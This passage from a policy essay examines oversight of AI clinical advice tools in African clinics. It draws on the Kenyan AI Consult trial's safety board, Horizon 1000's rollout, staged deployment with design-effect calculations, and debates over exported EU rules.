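The African Union's African Medicines Agency, based in Kigali, could carry out shared assessments. Its mandate includes medical devices as well as medicines. It could employ software specialists whom national regulators cannot easily recruit, and companies would find it harder to refuse error logs to a continental agency than to one small country. National regulators would still make the decisions, and shared assessment would reduce their work but not give them the power to act on the results.

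### What funders can require

The European Commission first used the term "ethics dumping" in 2013 and later funded a project called TRUST to find ways of preventing the practice. The project produced the Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings in 2018, with help from UNESCO and representatives of poorer countries. The code's name now refers to equitable research partnerships. The Commission made it a mandatory reference document for Horizon 2020, the EU research programme of the time, which is unrelated to Horizon 1000.

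The Commission can enforce the code because researchers want its grants. This is simpler than regulating them, since a funder can set conditions for work in a country where it has no legal authority. But the code does not bind a company or foundation that spends its own money, and it covers research rather than routine care. Horizon 1000 could fall outside it for both reasons.

OpenAI's announcement of Horizon 1000 includes no conditions on testing, incident reporting or when to stop. The partners may have agreed on some in private, but nurses and patients' groups cannot hold anyone to terms they have never seen. OpenAI promises to measure success by "what meaningfully improves care", which would be a good standard if the partners said how they would measure it.

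The Gates Foundation could release its money in stages, paying for the next group of clinics only after the results from the last group were public. It already funded the Kenyan trial, which had an independent safety board, so it has a model to follow. But the foundation and OpenAI have publicly set a target of 1,000 clinics by 2028, which gives the foundation a reason to be lenient in judging whether its own programme has met the conditions, so somebody else should make that judgement.

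### The safety board in the Kenyan trial

Many drug trials have an independent board that reviews results during the trial and can advise the sponsor to stop. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult had one with five members. Agweyu and colleagues had to report every death and hospital admission to the board, the sponsor and the ethics committees within 48 hours of learning about it, and send details within five working days. The board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial.

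It also received better information than a clinic's own incident reports would have given, because staff from outside Penda phoned the patients and outside doctors judged whether the tool had caused each suspected case.

The researchers set no rules in advance for stopping early if the tool worked well. In a drug trial, such a rule sets how strong the early results must be before researchers should offer the treatment to the comparison group. The threshold has to be strict because early results fluctuate. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective at each check, five checks during a trial raise the chance of at least one false success to about 14%.

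Agweyu and colleagues explain that they set no such rule because the tool advised clinicians and did not manage patients automatically. This is a weak reason, because if the tool had prevented many treatment failures, patients in the comparison group would have missed out whether or not a clinician made the final decision. The researchers who kept Indian women unscreened after another trial had shown a benefit faced the same problem.

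A better defence is that the rule would have been useless at the first review. Even if the tool halved the rate of treatment failure, the researchers expected about 10 failures among the 500 patients without it and five among the 500 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. A rule would have made more sense in a trial several times larger, which could also show whether the tool works.

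The lack of agreed limits on harm matters more. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial had no predefined safety framework, so the board had to judge for itself how much harm was too much. The trial's results show why a limit is hard to choose. The expert panel rated 11 of 1,000 replies behind red alerts as unsafe and inappropriate, the worst category. A board with a 1% limit would have paused the tool, while one with a 2% limit would have let it continue. The sample is too small to show whether the true rate is above 1%. Clinicians and patients' representatives should help to set the limit before anyone sees the results, because it depends on how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit.

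Software also fails in ways that a board for a drug trial would not look for. A configuration error gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to AI Consult, affecting 45 visits before staff corrected it. Nobody reported harm, but a similar mistake could switch on an untested version in every clinic at once. A board for AI should therefore see records of which version each clinic used and when.

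Tracking deaths and admissions can also miss slower harm. Clinicians with the tool classified 50% of eligible patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% in the comparison group. The researchers suggest, perhaps rightly, that the software had already recognised some of these patients as diabetic. If the software instead made clinicians less likely to look for diabetes, the resulting harm would appear years after a 14-day trial ended.

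### Expanding in stages

The Kenyan board's methods would have to change for a programme of 1,000 clinics. In the trial, 33 of about 9,700 patients were admitted to hospital or died. At the same rate, 1,000 clinics that each saw 50 patients a day would produce about 170 admissions and deaths daily, nearly all unrelated to the software. No board could investigate each one. A board could instead compare clinics with and without the tool, if the programme kept some clinics without it for long enough.

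A staged rollout would make that possible. The sponsor introduces the tool in one group of clinics at a time, and an independent board decides whether to continue:

| Stage | Who sees the advice | A reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Test on notes from past visits | Local doctors who review the replies | Too many dangerous replies |
| Use in a small group of clinics | Clinicians, with follow-up calls to patients | Staff cannot use the tool safely, or patients come to harm |
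| Wider use, with clinics joining in random order | Clinicians in the clinics that have joined | Patients there do worse than in clinics still waiting |

Testing the tool on past notes avoids the problem with Penda's shadow mode, which hid warnings about current patients from their clinicians. Giving clinics the tool in random order in the last stage provides researchers with a fair comparison without permanently denying it to any clinic. This need not delay the programme much, since a sponsor cannot equip 1,000 clinics on the same day.

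The number of clinics matters as much as the number of patients. People treated at the same clinic tend to have similar results, so each extra patient there adds less information than a patient from somewhere new. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect, the factor by which a study has to grow:

Design effect = 1 + (patients per group − 1) × correlation within a group

The Kenyan researchers assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a correlation of about 0.0056 between patients of the same clinician. Detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1.5% requires 40,000 patients. At 50 patients a day each, the 50 or so clinics where Rwanda planned to start would see that many in about 16 days. But if the same correlation applied within clinics, 800 patients from each of 50 clinics would give a design effect of about 5.5, and the 40,000 would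 be equivalent to only about 7,300 independent patients. Spread over some 450 clinics, with 90 patients each, they would be equivalent to about 27,000.

These figures assume that rural clinics vary no more than the clinicians in one Nairobi network, which is probably too optimistic. Comparing each clinic with its own earlier results would reduce the number of clinics needed. Either way, Horizon 1000 can learn from the first group of Rwandan clinics whether staff can use the tool and whether it often gives dangerous advice, but probably not whether patients recover more often. To find that out, it would have to plan the comparison before most of its clinics had the tool.

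A new model should go back to the first stage. This need not take long, because developers can rerun the same notes in hours and doctors need to read only a sample of the replies. The supplier can also switch off the software in every clinic at once. But a trial board can only recommend suspension, and it disbands when the trial ends. For routine use, the health ministry's contract with the supplier could give an independent board the power to pause the tool, and could specify who pays for the follow-up calls.

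### Do exported rules override local choices?

Conditions set in Brussels or Seattle can prevent a government in Kigali from making its own decision. European rules that depend on what companies do abroad have met strong resistance for this reason. Critics argue that the EU has too little connection to the conduct it regulates, and that countries should agree on rules together. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues, who favour more EU action, also warn that such rules can turn Western norms into the global standard.

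Defenders reply that Europe is only taking responsibility for harm that its companies and consumers may cause elsewhere. In cases about airline emissions and the treatment of animals, the EU's highest court has allowed the EU to apply conditions to conduct outside its territory. It would be strange to accept such conditions for animals but not for patients in drug trials.

Only some safeguards can travel with the tool without taking decisions away from the host country. If the EU refuses to buy a drug because the sponsor tested it without consent, the host country can still use the drug. But if an American company withdraws a product everywhere because American regulators disliked it, as happened with RotaShield, other countries lose a choice they might have made differently. A rule that no AI tool may reach Rwanda until a European assessor approves it would be objectionable for the same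 reason. Requiring a sponsor to report errors and publish results leaves the decision with Rwanda and gives its ministry better information for making it.

An international agreement would answer the objection more fully, but progress is slow. The Council of Europe finished a convention on AI and human rights in 2024, but van Kolfschooten and colleagues note that it imposes few strict requirements and that many states may never ratify it.

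Poorer countries can also tighten the rules themselves. India did so when it updated its trial regulations in 2019, a change that van Kolfschooten and colleagues link to the cervical screening trials. Stricter rules may lead a sponsor to take a useful study elsewhere. With AI, the sponsor may instead stay and deploy the tool without a study. A government that wants stricter rules for trials should therefore apply similar safety conditions to pilots and routine use. Rwanda already requires insurance and public registration for trials of medical software, and could extend both requirements to Horizon 1000 without waiting for a foreign regulator.
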